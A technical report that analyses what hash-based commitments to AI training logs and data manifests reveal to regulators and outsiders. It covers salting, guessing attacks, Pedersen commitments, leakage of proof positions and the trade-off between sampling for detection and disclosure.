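An entry that nobody can guess from its hash today may become guessable later. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (Inselvini, 2019) describes an anonymous forum in which a server limits spam by signing the hash of each post before it appears. The server cannot read the post when it signs, but it can store the hash with the sender's identity, then hash each post that appears and match it to its author. Similarly, if a confidential document leaks five years after training, anyone who kept the old proofs can hash the document and check whether it matches one of the hashes in them.

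### Can a random seed act as a salt?

Peigné and colleagues commit to the description of a training step by publishing a hash that includes H(arch_spec), but they keep the description private. A rival might guess much of it, because the paper lists its fields and the program that checks the proofs is public. Peigné and colleagues accept that outsiders can infer the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model. If ten other settings, such as layer width and batch size, have 20 plausible values each, there are about 10^13 combinations. If the description is 10 kilobytes long and H is SHA-256, one RTX 4090 could hash them all in about 21 hours.

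But the description also contains random seeds. A guess with the wrong seed fails even if every other setting is right, so a seed can act as a salt, but only if it is long, random and secret. Peigné and colleagues keep the seeds secret, but they state no minimum length and do not require the developer to choose them unpredictably.

The seed's length matters greatly to an observer who has guessed every other setting and wants to confirm the guess. With a 32-bit seed, one card needs about half a minute. With a 64-bit seed, one card needs around 4,200 years, but ten thousand cards need only about five months. Searching for a random 128-bit seed is infeasible. Researchers often pick short, memorable seeds, which an attacker would try first. Chen and colleagues, for example, used 911 in their medical experiments.

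A seed can also leak through other records. The shuffling seed determines which items go into each batch. If the developer opens a log entry that lists a batch's contents, an observer who has the dataset in its original order can test short seeds against that list, without knowing anything about the architecture. A seed recovered this way no longer protects the description. The seed could never serve as a salt in some other designs, because *OVIG* publishes its seeds and Srivastava and colleagues give theirs to the auditor.

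The dataset tree contains no seed, so its safety depends on what the developer publishes. Publishing only the combined hash of the description, the dataset root and the initial weights is much safer than publishing the three hashes separately, because someone testing a guess must get all three parts right. A long secret seed in the description would then protect the dataset root as well. If the developer publishes the three hashes separately, anyone can test a public dataset against the published dataset root. Peigné and colleagues describe both versions, with three separate public values in their overview and worked example but only the combined hash in the formal appendix.

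The proofs' zero-knowledge guarantee does not stop someone from testing guesses about unopened entries against the roots. It limits only what the proofs add to the public record, and the roots are already in that record.

### Publishing hashes so that others can test them

A membership test leaks information from a confidential log, but it is the purpose of the system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). The system is meant to let readers of machine-learning papers check which data a model's developer used, for example to rule out training on the test questions. Software running alongside the training records every update in a signed chain of hashes. It also repeats a random share of the updates, 1% in the main experiments, to check that the developer carried them out as declared.

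The software hashes each batch of data in two ways. The first hash includes secret material that changes with every use, so outsiders cannot test guesses against it. The second is a rolling hash, which anyone can test. It treats the text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words, each with a number) and hashes every run of L consecutive tokens:

```
h_r = t_r·a^(L-1) + t_(r+1)·a^(L-2) + ... + t_(r+L-1)   mod p
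```

Here t_r is the number of the r-th token, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. A publisher can convert an article into tokens, compute its rolling hashes and look for them in the record. If they are there, the developer used the text, and if none are, the developer did not use that exact text in the recorded run. The test would miss a paraphrase, because changing one token alters every run of tokens that contains it.

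Liu and Sharma also built a public leaderboard that makes these comparisons. It checks the hashes from each training run against known datasets, and shows the name of any matching dataset and the percentage of the text it identified. For quick searches, it stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally matches one that was never stored.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They say that the record does not reveal the training method, and that undeclared data can stay private, except for the fact that the developer used some.

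The rolling hash formula implies a larger leak. This is a deduction from the formula, and Liu and Sharma do not report it. If a and p are public and the record keeps the hashes in order, an observer can combine two consecutive hashes so that all the tokens they share cancel out:

```
h_(r+1) - a·h_r = t_(r+L) - a^L·t_r   mod p
```

For example, if the tokens are the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, with L = 3, a = 10 and the prime left out for simplicity, the hashes are 314, 141 and 415. Subtracting 10 times the first hash from the second gives 141 − 3,140 = −2,999, which must equal the fourth digit minus 1,000 times the first. This is only possible if the first digit is 3 and the fourth is 1.

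The models in the experiments had a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens. An observer can try each token as t_r and keep the one for which t_(r+L) is also a valid token number. If p is around 2^61, a wrong pair fits in about one in 230 million cases. Repeating this along the text recovers every token of any sequence at least 2L tokens long, even if the observer has never seen the text.

Hashing each run of tokens cryptographically would prevent this calculation, but someone could still guess the tokens because the runs overlap. Someone who knows L − 1 consecutive tokens of a document, perhaps from a published quotation, can try all 100,288 possible next tokens and see which hash appears in the record. They can then use the token they found to guess the one after it, and repeat this to the end of the document.

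## Do salted leaves stop the guessing?

Salted leaves stop the guessing attack if every entry has its own long, random salt and the salts of unopened entries stay secret. In the seven-leaf tree, the leaf for d2 becomes:

```
c = H(tag || s2 || H(d2))
```

s2 is a 32-byte salt generated for this entry alone, and the tag is a fixed string that marks the input as a leaf. To open d2, the developer sends the entry, its salt and the usual sibling hashes. The regulator recomputes c and continues to the root as before. The salt adds 32 bytes to each opening, or less than 10 kilobytes to a sample of 300 entries.

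If the developer opens d3 instead, the regulator still receives c and knows the format of d2. But hashing the correct version of d2 without s2 no longer gives c, and there are 2^256 possible salts to try with each version.

Salting leaves is an older idea than AI auditing. A 2014 patent application by Buldas and Truu, *Verification System and Method with Extra Security for Lower-Entropy Input Records*, describes hashing a random number together with each record to protect records that are easily guessed. *Trust but Verify* (Tsao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) puts random values in the leaves of a Merkle tree over a ride-hailing company's trips, so that the company can answer a city's questions without handing over the trip data. The format shown above comes from NoCherry, which *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents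 as a way to audit private datasets such as secret AI benchmarks.

### Why unopened entries stay hidden

The security argument treats the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function that gives an unrelated random output for every new input. c then looks like a random number to anyone who has never hashed an input containing s2. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a paper on guarding digital assets, an observer who computes q hashes can improve their chance of telling two candidate entries apart by at most q/2^λ, where λ is the length of the salt in bits.

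A million RTX 4090 cards running for a year would compute about 2^79 hashes. Their chance of guessing the salt would be at most about 1 in 500 trillion for a 128-bit salt and 1 in 2^177 for a 256-bit salt.

An inclusion proof also contains hashes from higher in the tree, such as g and l. *Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2025) proves that these don't help an observer guess the entries. In the proof, the observer picks two versions of a dataset and receives every hash in the tree, plus the salts of all entries that are the same in both versions. The observer still can't tell which version is in the tree, because the inner hashes depend only on the leaf hashes, and those look equally random either way. Salts also prevent the search for public datasets, since nobody can rebuild a subtree without the salts of all its entries.

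Binding still depends on collision resistance. If a developer could open c both as the true d2 and as a doctored version, the two openings would be different inputs with the same hash. The salt gives the developer more freedom, because the developer can try any number of salts with both versions before committing and look for a match. With SHA-256, that search still takes around 2^128 evaluations.

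The format must make clear where each part of the hash input starts. Suppose a format hashed a salt of any length followed by the raw entry. A salt ending in the character 1, followed by the entry "250", would be the same string as a shorter salt followed by "1250", so the developer could open one leaf as two different numbers. Fixed lengths prevent this. With a one-byte tag, a salted leaf has 65 bytes of input, the same as an inner node, so the two need different tags in the first byte.

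Collision resistance alone doesn't make a leaf hiding, whether or not it is salted, so Karamuk and colleagues list separate assumptions for hiding and binding.

### How salts fail

The simplest mistake is to use one salt for the whole log. A shared salt protects the entries only until the first opening, because opening d3 also reveals the salt for d2 to the regulator. The regulator can then search for d2 in 0.08 seconds again, and can do the same for every other entry whose leaf hash it holds, including hashes from earlier proofs.

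A salt can also be too short. The table shows how long one RTX 4090 would need to try every combination of salt and entry at the benchmark speed of 22.1 billion hashes per second.

| Salt length | One known document | Log line with 60,000 versions | Log line with 1.7 billion versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Instant | Instant | 0.08 seconds |
| 32 bits | 0.2 seconds | 3.2 hours | 10.6 years |
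| 64 bits | 26 years | 1.6 million years | 46 billion years |
| 128 bits | Over 10^20 years | Over 10^25 years | Over 10^29 years |

A publisher checking whether a manifest contains a certain article has only one candidate to test, so the salt has to provide all the protection. A thousand GPUs could try every possible 64-bit salt in about ten days.

The IETF, which sets internet standards, publishes SD-JWT (RFC 9901), a format for digital credentials whose holders can reveal some fields, such as a name, and keep others hidden behind salted hashes. Hidden fields can have the same guessing problem as training logs, because dates of birth are as easy to guess as losses and timestamps. The standard recommends at least 128 random bits for each salt. It requires a new salt for each field and requires that nobody can work out the unrevealed salts from the revealed ones.

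A long salt can fail that last requirement if it comes from the wrong random number generator. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, is designed for simulations, and anyone who has seen 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can compute all the later ones. A 32-byte salt uses eight outputs, so someone who has seen 78 consecutive openings could compute the remaining salts. Training scripts also often fix the random seed to make results repeatable. If the salts come from the same seeded generator, anyone who guesses or receives the seed can regenerate them. Salts should come from the operating system's cryptographic generator.

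Computing the salt from the entry, for example as H(d2), avoids having to store it but adds no protection, since an observer can compute the matching salt for each guess. A salt based on a file name or step number fails in the same way if the observer can guess that name or number.

Good salts can still leak. A developer who keeps them in a separate file might send that file to a contractor or leave it in a backup, and a thief with the file and old proofs can start guessing entries without obtaining the log. If the developer destroys the salts once it no longer needs to open the log, a thief can't use stolen proofs to check guesses or match a document that leaks years later.

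Finally, a developer can reuse salts across logs. If it copies the early entries of one log and their salts into another, the matching hashes reveal that the two models have a common ancestor, just as in an unsalted tree. The IETF requires fresh salts when an issuer makes several copies of one credential, so that verifiers cannot link the copies.

### Generating all the salts from one key

Storing a separate salt for each entry takes 32 megabytes for a million log entries and 32 gigabytes for a manifest of a billion items. A developer can avoid this by computing the salts from a single secret key K:

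```
s_i = HMAC-SHA256( K, log ID || i )
```

HMAC is a standard way to hash a message with a key. Cryptographers treat it as a pseudorandom function, meaning someone without the key cannot tell its outputs from random values, even after seeing many of them. Opening d3 therefore reveals s3 but doesn't help anyone compute s2. The log ID gives each log different salts, so a copied entry gets a new hash. Karamuk and colleagues' software also derives all salts from one secret, and it uses a new secret for each commitment.

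If the developer hashed each salt to get the next one, so that s4 = H(s3), then opening d3 would reveal the salts of all later entries. Computing every salt directly from the key K avoids this, but a thief who steals K can test guesses against every entry.

### NoCherry

NoCherry deals with a data owner who wants to show a good sample and hide the rest. The owner commits to all items and registers the commitment with several independent servers. Random numbers that the owner cannot predict, drawn from a public source, then determine which items to reveal. An item is a file or a folder, so a developer could use the protocol for a data manifest or a training log with one file per entry.

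NoCherry does not use a Merkle tree yet. The owner signs a list of all the salted hashes, and Karamuk and colleagues leave a Merkle version for future work. Everyone who receives the list has the hash of every item, whereas an inclusion proof in a million-entry log contains at most 20 hashes. Sharing the full list does not weaken the secrecy of the items if the salts are sound, but it takes more space, at about 67 bytes per item or 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items. Karamuk and colleagues identify the list's size as the main obstacle to larger datasets.

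Salting takes little time. On an Apple M3 Max laptop, computing the salted hashes for 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds and signing the list took 85. Reading and hashing the files themselves takes much longer, about 25 seconds for 10 gibibytes. Checking the openings for 10,000 revealed items took under half a second, and each opening was 291 bytes. These measurements are for version 0.5.0 of the format, which nobody has yet used in production.

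The salts hide the items but not the description of the list. According to Karamuk and colleagues, a commitment discloses the following before the owner reveals anything:

- the number of items
- the sampling rate, which is the share of items the owner will have to reveal
- the sampling mode, which is either a fixed number of items or an independent draw for each one
- the name of the series the commitment belongs to and its number in that series, if the owner uses them
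- any metadata the owner adds

Metadata can reveal some of what the salts hide. If a developer writes "licensed news archive, second delivery" in the metadata field, a reader can learn the source without guessing. The signed object also contains the owner's public key and a timestamp.

### Pedersen commitments

A Pedersen commitment hides a number using algebra instead of a hash. Both parties agree on a large group, in which they can multiply elements, and on two elements g and h. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random secret r and computes:

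```
C = g^m · h^r
```

A toy version uses g = 2 and h = 3 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The developer commits to m = 5 with r = 2 and gets 2^5 · 3^2 = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12. But m = 7 with r = 10 also gives 12, and so does every other number from 0 to 10 with the right r. An observer who sees 12 therefore learns nothing about m, however much computing power they have. Porechna calls this perfect hiding. A salted hash, by contrast, hides an entry only from observers who can't search through all the salts.

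The same property limits binding, because a second opening always exists and a developer who can find it can cheat. In the toy version, finding it is easy for anyone who notices that 3 is the remainder of 2^8. In a group with around 2^256 elements, writing h as a power of g is a discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers cannot feasibly solve. A developer who chose h could know that power from the start, so g and h should come from a public procedure that rules this out.

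A developer with a large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and use them to open old Pedersen commitments to any value, though the computer would not reveal the numbers inside. Salted hashes would be more resistant. Porechna estimates that a quantum attacker would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit salt but only about 2^64 to find a 128-bit one, which is a good reason to use 32-byte salts. Porechna also cites a US executive order of June 2026 that requires important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. A regulator who expects to open training records in the 2030s should plan for the same risk.

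The main attraction of Pedersen commitments is that anyone can add the hidden numbers by multiplying the commitments:

```
(g^m1 · h^r1) · (g^m2 · h^r2) = g^(m1+m2) · h^(r1+r2)
```

In the toy version, a second commitment, to 3 with r = 4, gives 4. The product 12 · 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is also the commitment to 8 with r = 6.

A developer could use this to prove its total training compute. It would commit to each step's FLOP count separately, and the regulator would multiply the commitments together. The developer would then reveal only the total and the sum of its random values, and the regulator could check the total against a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP without seeing any single step's count.

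This has several drawbacks. The regulator needs every step's commitment, about 32 megabytes for a million steps, because it can't add up the steps from the root alone. Each commitment also takes more computation than a hash. And exponents wrap around, so a developer could lower the total by committing one step to a huge number that acts as a negative number. To rule this out, the developer has to prove in zero knowledge that each step's number is within a plausible range.

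Totals can also reveal individual counts. If the regulator receives the total for steps 1 to 500 and later the total for steps 1 to 501, subtracting the first from the second gives the count for step 501.

A less demanding option is to write a running total in each log entry and open the last one. The regulator can sample neighbouring pairs of entries to check that the total rises by the right amount, but the sample could miss a few false jumps. Pedersen commitments are therefore worth the extra work when the regulator needs an exact total over many confidential numbers. They offer little for documents or ordinary log lines, which nobody needs to add. Inselvini chose a salted hash for the anonymous forum because the forum didn't need addition, and hashing can be faster and is more widely available.

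*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does need totals. It lets a developer prove that it adapted a language model using only permitted data. The developer can promise limits for each pass through the data, such as a maximum number of examples in one language. Counters in Pedersen commitments or a related scheme let it prove that it kept to those limits without revealing which examples it used.

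The leaves of the dataset tree are unsalted hashes of each example, its label and its metadata. In one mode, the developer reveals ordinary inclusion proofs for the examples it used, so anyone who receives them can test guesses about neighbouring examples. The hidden counters don't prevent this.

### What the regulator loses

Salting blocks the guessing attack for everyone, including regulators, who could otherwise use it for inspections. If the manifest is unsalted, a regulator who suspects that a developer trained on a pirated book collection can hash the collection and look for matches among the hashes it already holds, without telling the developer what it is looking for. With salts, the regulator has to ask the developer about the collection, which reveals its suspicion.

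Salting also prevents a regulator from comparing logs by their hashes. The regulator can no longer tell from them that two companies trained on the same data, or that a supposedly new model continues an earlier training run. Nor can it use them to spot duplicates within one log, such as genuine entries a developer repeated to pad a thin record.

Salting can also make it harder for whistleblowers to prove what a log contains. Anyone who knows the content of an unsalted leaf can open it, as Porechna notes about hash commitments in general. An employee who leaves with a copy of an unsalted log entry and its inclusion proof could therefore show a regulator that the entry is in the committed record. With a salted leaf, the employee would also need the salt.

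A developer that loses its salts can't open its record, even if it still has every entry. Losing them may help a developer hide entries it doesn't want checked. Karamuk and colleagues recommend counting a selected item as failed if the owner does not open it, which would make losing salts as risky as falsifying entries. Auditing standards also count items that an auditor cannot examine as failed.

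With a single key, losing one file makes the whole log unusable, so a backup is essential. One option is Shamir secret sharing, which Porechna uses to protect approvals of financial transactions. It splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can restore it and any smaller number reveals nothing. The developer, the regulator and an independent custodian could each hold one share of K, and any two could restore it. The regulator could not read anything alone, but with the custodian's help it could recover a key that the developer says it has lost. But until someone restores the key, the regulator has to trust that the developer split the right one.

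### Giving some of the checks back

The developer can give the regulator the salts for chosen entries without revealing the entries. If the regulator thinks that d2 is a particular document, it can hash that document with s2 and compare the result with c. Once s2 is disclosed, the regulator and anyone who obtains its copy of the salt can test any guess about d2.

The developer can limit this to one part of the log by generating its salts through a tree of keys:

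```
K_left  = HMAC-SHA256( K, "left" )
K_right = HMAC-SHA256( K, "right" )
```

Each key produces two more in the same way until there is one salt per entry. In the seven-leaf example, K_left is enough to compute the salts for d0 to d3, but not for the last three entries. The regulator could ask for the key to one data source in the manifest and test that part freely.

This doesn't help if the regulator has no idea where in the manifest a document might be. It would need all the salts to search everywhere, and its file, if stolen, would then be as dangerous as the file for an unsalted manifest. It is safer to run the search on an isolated computer that holds the key and reports only whether it found a match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar environment for repeating computations.

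The regulator could make logs comparable again by giving several developers the same secret key and having them compute each salt from the key and the item's hash. Identical items would then have identical leaves in every manifest, and the regulator could check the manifests for known documents itself. Outsiders could not test guesses without the key, although they could see when two leaves match. Every developer holding the key could still test guesses against the others' manifests. Separate keys for each developer would prevent that, but the regulator could then compare only runs by the same developer.

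The developer can also prove that a document is absent. It builds a second tree with the same items, sorted by a number computed from each one. Suppose the numbers are 12, 31, 58 and 77, and the regulator asks about a document whose number is 40. The developer opens 31 and 58 and shows that they are neighbours. If the tree is sorted correctly, 40 would have to be between them, so the document is not in the tree.

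If these numbers were plain document hashes, each such proof would expose two of them to guessing. A verifiable random function avoids this by computing the numbers with a secret key, and the key's owner can prove that each number is correct without revealing the key. The regulator also has to check that the second tree is in order and contains everything in the first. It can pick random entries from the manifest and ask the developer to show each one in its proper place, but this sample would probably miss a single omitted document. The proof also covers only exact copies, so a version with one changed character would have a different number and could still be in the manifest.

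## What do positions and repeated openings reveal?

Salts hide the contents of unopened entries, but every inclusion proof shows where the opened entry sits in the log. A regulator who opens many entries also learns about the log as a whole, because those entries are a sample of it.

### Reading the position from the proof

The sides on which the siblings go spell out the leaf index in binary. Start with the sibling nearest the root and write 1 for each sibling on the left and 0 for each one on the right. In the seven-leaf tree, this gives:

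| Opened entry | Siblings, from the root down | Digits | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | l right, h right, b right | 000 | 0 |
| d3 | l right, g left, c left | 011 | 3 |
| d4 | k left, j right, f right | 100 | 4 |
| d6 | k left, i left | 11, then 0 for the skipped row | 6 |

(d6 has no partner in the bottom row, so a verifier who knows the tree size adds a 0 for that row.)

Deleting the index and the directions from the file would not hide the position. Each of the twenty sibling hashes can go on the left or the right, which gives 2^20 arrangements, about a million, and only the correct one produces the root. An ordinary laptop can try them all within seconds.

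The regulator needs the position to confirm that the developer opened the entry it requested. *The Merkle Mountain Belt* (Cevallos, Hambrock and Stewart, 2025), a paper on commitments to growing lists, includes each sibling's side in the proof so that the verifier can check the item's index. Without that check, a developer asked for entry 417,302 could open any other true entry instead, which would defeat random spot checks.

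In a chronological log, an entry's index shows roughly when it was recorded. Entry 920,000 in a log of a million, for example, comes from the last tenth of the run. The index adds nothing if the entry already states its step number, but some entries might list only the documents in a batch. Suppose the developer trains on web text for most of the run and then switches to textbooks and code. If entry 899,000 lists web pages and entry 901,000 lists textbooks, the switch probably happened between them. The timing of such a switch is part of the training recipe, which rivals would like to copy.

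Positions and timestamps together also show how fast the developer logged entries. If entries 200,000 and 300,000 are ten days apart, the developer logged about 10,000 entries a day between them. A much slower stretch elsewhere suggests a crash or a shortage of chips.

Positions in a data manifest can show how much data came from one source. Developers may well list sources one after another. If so, two items from the same publisher at positions 200,000 and 450,000 mean that the publisher supplied at least 250,000 items.

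Akgül and colleagues treat the index as something a developer may want to hide. Their fine-tuning system has a mode that reveals ordinary inclusion proofs and a private mode that hides which examples went into each batch. They report no measurable leakage of indices in the private mode.

### The length of a proof

The number of hashes in a proof can also give away an entry's position. In the seven-leaf tree, the proof for the first leaf has three hashes (b, h and l), while the proof for the last leaf has two (i and k). All proofs have the same length if the number of entries is a power of two. Otherwise, under the tree rules of Laurie and colleagues, some entries near the end have shorter proofs. For a log of exactly one million entries, the lengths are:

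| Entries | Hashes per proof | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| First 983,040 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| Next 16,384 | 19 | 608 bytes |
| Next 512 | 15 | 480 bytes |
| Last 64 | 12 | 384 bytes |

Anyone who knows the size of this log and sees a proof with 12 hashes can tell that the entry is one of the last 64. If all entries have the same length, an eavesdropper could work this out from the size of an encrypted message.

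A proof's length also reveals information about the tree's size. A 20-hash proof for the first entry means that the log has between 524,289 and 1,048,576 entries. A proof for the last entry reveals more, because this is the only entry whose siblings are all on the left. Someone who sees such a proof and knows that the entry's index is 999,999 can conclude that the log has exactly one million entries.

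Some newer tree designs make proof length depend much more strongly on position. The structure by Cevallos and colleagues gives recent items short proofs, since blockchain users mostly ask about recent data. By their formula, the average proof has at most about 7 hashes for the tenth-newest item and at most about 30 for the millionth-newest. A developer might choose this structure because adding log entries takes little work. The length of each proof would then show roughly how old the entry was when the developer produced the proof.

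### Several proofs from one tree

Proofs for entries that are close together in the tree share most of their hashes. The proofs for d2 (d, g and l) and d3 (c, g and l) share g and l, while the proof for d0 (b, h and l) shares only l with them. An observer can therefore tell that d2 and d3 are closer to each other than either is to d0, even if someone has removed the indices. In a log with 20-hash proofs, two entries whose proofs share the 15 hashes nearest the root lie in the same block of 32 entries.

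Developers can use this overlap to save space by combining proofs. *Compact Merkle Multiproofs* (Ramabaja and Avdullahu, 2020) gives an example with eight leaves in which three separate proofs need nine hashes but a combined proof needs four. To open both d2 and d3, the developer would send only g and l, because the regulator can compute c and d from the entries. The combined proof is no more private than separate ones, since the regulator can compute all the hashes the developer left out. In Ramabaja and Avdullahu's version, the combined proof also comes with a list of all the opened positions.

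Further openings also reveal hashes that each cover fewer unopened entries. After the developer opens d3, the regulator has only the hash l for the last three entries. If the developer then opens d4, the proof contains f and j, the leaf hashes of d5 and d6, so in an unsalted tree the regulator can test guesses about each entry separately. If the developer opens 100 random entries in an unsalted log of 1,000, the regulator also receives the leaf hashes of about 90 unopened neighbours.

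### Hidden parts that the tree's shape reveals

*Leakage-Free Integrity Assurance for Tree Data Structures* (Kundu and Bertino, 2009) describes a more general problem with records that are themselves trees, such as a document with sections and subsections, when some readers are allowed to see only certain parts. To check those parts, a reader needs the hashes and positions of hidden parts, and so learns that the hidden parts exist and what order they come in.

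Their example is a fictitious hospital record with three main branches: critical diseases, patient ID and contact details. A cashier may see everything except the diseases. To verify the record, the cashier's software receives a hash for a hidden branch to the left of the other two. The cashier knows the hospital's standard format, so the hidden branch must be the one for critical diseases, and the patient must have at least one. If the hospital treats only a few such diseases, the cashier may be able to guess which. (This assumes that the records of patients without a critical disease lack the branch.)

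A nurse who is allowed to see only one chemotherapy session can tell from the accompanying hashes that the patient had another session, two other types of treatment for the same cancer, and a second critical disease. If the branches are in chronological order, the nurse also learns whether the other session came earlier or later.

Kundu and Bertino conclude that salting stops readers from guessing the contents but does not fully prevent them from inferring information from the structure. They propose replacing the Merkle hashes with a signature scheme.

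The hospital record leaks so much because its branches have meanings. In the seven-leaf tree, the number of entries alone determines the shape, so the hash c shows only that a third entry exists, which the regulator already knew from the tree size. A flat list of entries keeps this advantage, but a developer could lose it by organising the tree by topic. Suppose a log had one branch for ordinary training steps, one for restarts and a third that existed only if there had been a safety incident. Any proof that contained a hash for the third branch would reveal that there had been an incident, even with perfect salts.

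### Proving that something is absent

A developer can prove that a document is absent from a sorted manifest by opening the two items on either side of its place. The blog post *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* gives the example of a list containing 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14, whose owner shows that 8 is absent by opening 7 and 9. The verifier has to see both numbers to check that 8 belongs between them, so a proof of absence reveals two items from the list.

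Repeated questions can expose nearly everything. For example, asking about 4, 8, 10 and 12 reveals six of the eight numbers (3, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 13).

This is a known problem in the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. *RFC 7129* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains how DNSSEC, the system's security extension, proves that a name does not exist. If a.example.org and d.example.org are neighbours in the sorted list, a signed record links the two, which proves that b.example.org does not exist. But anyone can follow these records from name to name and rebuild the whole list, a practice called zone walking.

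A later version links hashes of the names, but attackers can still guess the names. *NSEC5* (Goldberg, Naor and colleagues, 2014) cites a tool that tested up to 2^34 guesses a day on a standard laptop. At the benchmark speed used earlier, one RTX 4090 can test that many SHA-256 guesses in under a second. The standard adds a salt, but it is public and shared by all names in a zone, so it doesn't stop the guessing.

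Goldberg and colleagues proved that a design in which the server only computes hashes cannot both prevent false answers and keep the other names private. The server must perform a public-key operation, such as signing, for each negative answer. The verifiable random functions described earlier meet this requirement.

Measures against cheating can expose still more items. A dishonest owner could put 7 next to 9 and hide 8 elsewhere in the tree, and then prove both that 8 is present and that 8 is absent. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* describes a fix in which every inner node also records the smallest and largest item below it. But the proof must then include these values along the path, so in the example, the absence proof for 8 would reveal 2, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 14. The post recommends a Merkle trie instead, in which each item's digits (or those of its hash) determine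 its place. An absence proof there shows either an empty place or one other item.

### Estimating the whole from a sample

Random openings let the regulator estimate what the whole record contains. If the regulator opens 500 random items from a manifest of a billion and 60 of them come from licensed news archives, the best estimate is that 12% of the manifest, or 120 million items, comes from such archives.

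Auditors routinely make such projections. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US body that oversees company auditors, gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. Since the sample covers one twentieth of the items, the auditor projects $60,000 of overstatements across all 1,000. A rival that obtains the regulator's file can use the same arithmetic to estimate the developer's data mix.

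The precision depends on the number of openings. Pollsters express it as a margin of error, which AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, calls "the price you pay for not talking to everyone". If a source's share of the manifest is p and the regulator opens m random items, the margin at 95% confidence is:

```
1.96 · √( p · (1 - p) / m )
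```

About 95 in 100 samples give an estimate within this margin of the true share. For 500 openings and a share near one half, the margin is about 4.4 percentage points. Dummies' *how sample size affects the margin of error* gives a similar figure for a poll of 500 people. The margin is smaller for shares further from one half. For the news archives it is 2.8 points, so their true share is probably between 9% and 15%.

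The size of the manifest hardly affects the margin, unless the regulator opens a large part of it. Five hundred items out of a billion are 0.00005% of the manifest, yet they reveal every source's share to within about 4.4 points. A developer who compares the number of opened items with the total would greatly underestimate how much it has disclosed. (These are shares of items. If each entry also gives the document's length, the regulator can estimate shares of the text as well.)

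Salting doesn't prevent this, because the regulator works from contents that the developer has opened. If the audit is sound, the developer also can't choose a misleading sample. In *OVIG*, for example, choosing training intervals at random guards against cheating but also makes the opened intervals representative of the run.

Some features of a training log are even easier to recover than shares. The learning rate usually follows a smooth curve. With 500 random openings from a million entries, the regulator has a point on that curve about every 2,000 entries, which is enough to draw nearly all of it. From the same openings, the regulator can trace the loss and locate a sudden change, such as a switch to new data, to within about 4,000 entries on average.

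### Weighing detection against disclosure

Opening more entries makes it more likely that the regulator finds a false one. Karamuk and colleagues calculated the chances for their sampling protocol, NoCherry. If k of n items are bad and the owner must open m of them at random, the chance of opening at least one bad item is:

```
1 - C(n-k, m) / C(n, m)
```

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad item. For 1,000 items, of which the owner opens 100, the results are:

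| Bad items among 1,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.653 |
| 50 | 0.996 |

A 10% sample is therefore very likely to catch widespread falsification but likely to miss a single false entry. That entry could matter a great deal, for example if it hides a banned dataset that the developer listed as a single item.

The same formula gives the chance of exposing an item the developer has a legitimate reason to keep confidential. If one supplier provided 50 of the 1,000 items, the sample includes at least one of them with probability 0.996. Random sampling cannot favour false entries over confidential ones, because nobody knows which entries are false until someone examines them.

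The regulator can reduce disclosure by accepting a little less certainty. It needs to open only 57 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 bad ones. The developer then keeps 43 more items confidential, but the margin of error for a share near one half grows from 9.3 to 12.6 points. This does not work when falsification is rare, because a 95% chance of finding a single bad item requires opening 950 of the 1,000.

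Penalties can partly make up for uncertain detection. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a developer that cares only about its average profit, if getting caught costs at least nine times the gain from cheating.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad item on sight and that the developer gets only one draw. A developer that secretly makes five commitments to the same data, each with its own random sample, can present the one whose sample has the fewest bad items. With ten bad items in the data, its chance of escaping detection rises from 0.35 to 0.88. NoCherry counters this by having independent servers register only one commitment under each agreed name.

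Karamuk and colleagues warn that repeated audits of one private dataset, even honest ones, disclose a growing share of it. If a developer uses one manifest for ten models and the regulator opens a new random 10% each time, the regulator will have seen about 65% of the items by the end and will have had the same chance of finding a single bad item. Reusing its earlier sample would avoid further disclosure, but the regulator would learn nothing new about the manifest, and if the developer had to commit to a new version, it would know which items it could safely falsify.

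### Records left out of the tree

The regulator learns nothing about records that the developer never put in the tree, however many entries it opens. If a developer trains on a pirated book collection and leaves the books out of the manifest, opening every entry would not reveal them. The PCAOB makes the same point about company accounts, where an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from a source that would include the omitted items, such as shipping documents for sales that the company never recorded.

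Karamuk and colleagues likewise rely on the surrounding audit process to establish that the committed set is complete. For a training log, the regulator could start from records that the developer does not control, such as the counts from an auditor's own network taps. For a manifest, it could start from suppliers' invoices or delivery records and ask the developer to open the matching items. These openings reveal less about the manifest's overall composition than a random sample would, and they show the developer which suppliers the regulator is looking at.

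## What do tree sizes and record counts reveal?

The size of a log can reveal how much computation went into a training run. Under the Certificate Transparency rules, everyone who checks a proof learns the exact size. Laurie and colleagues include it in the signed statement that contains the root and in every inclusion proof. The verifier needs it to order the siblings correctly, and rejects any proof whose leaf index is not smaller than the tree size.

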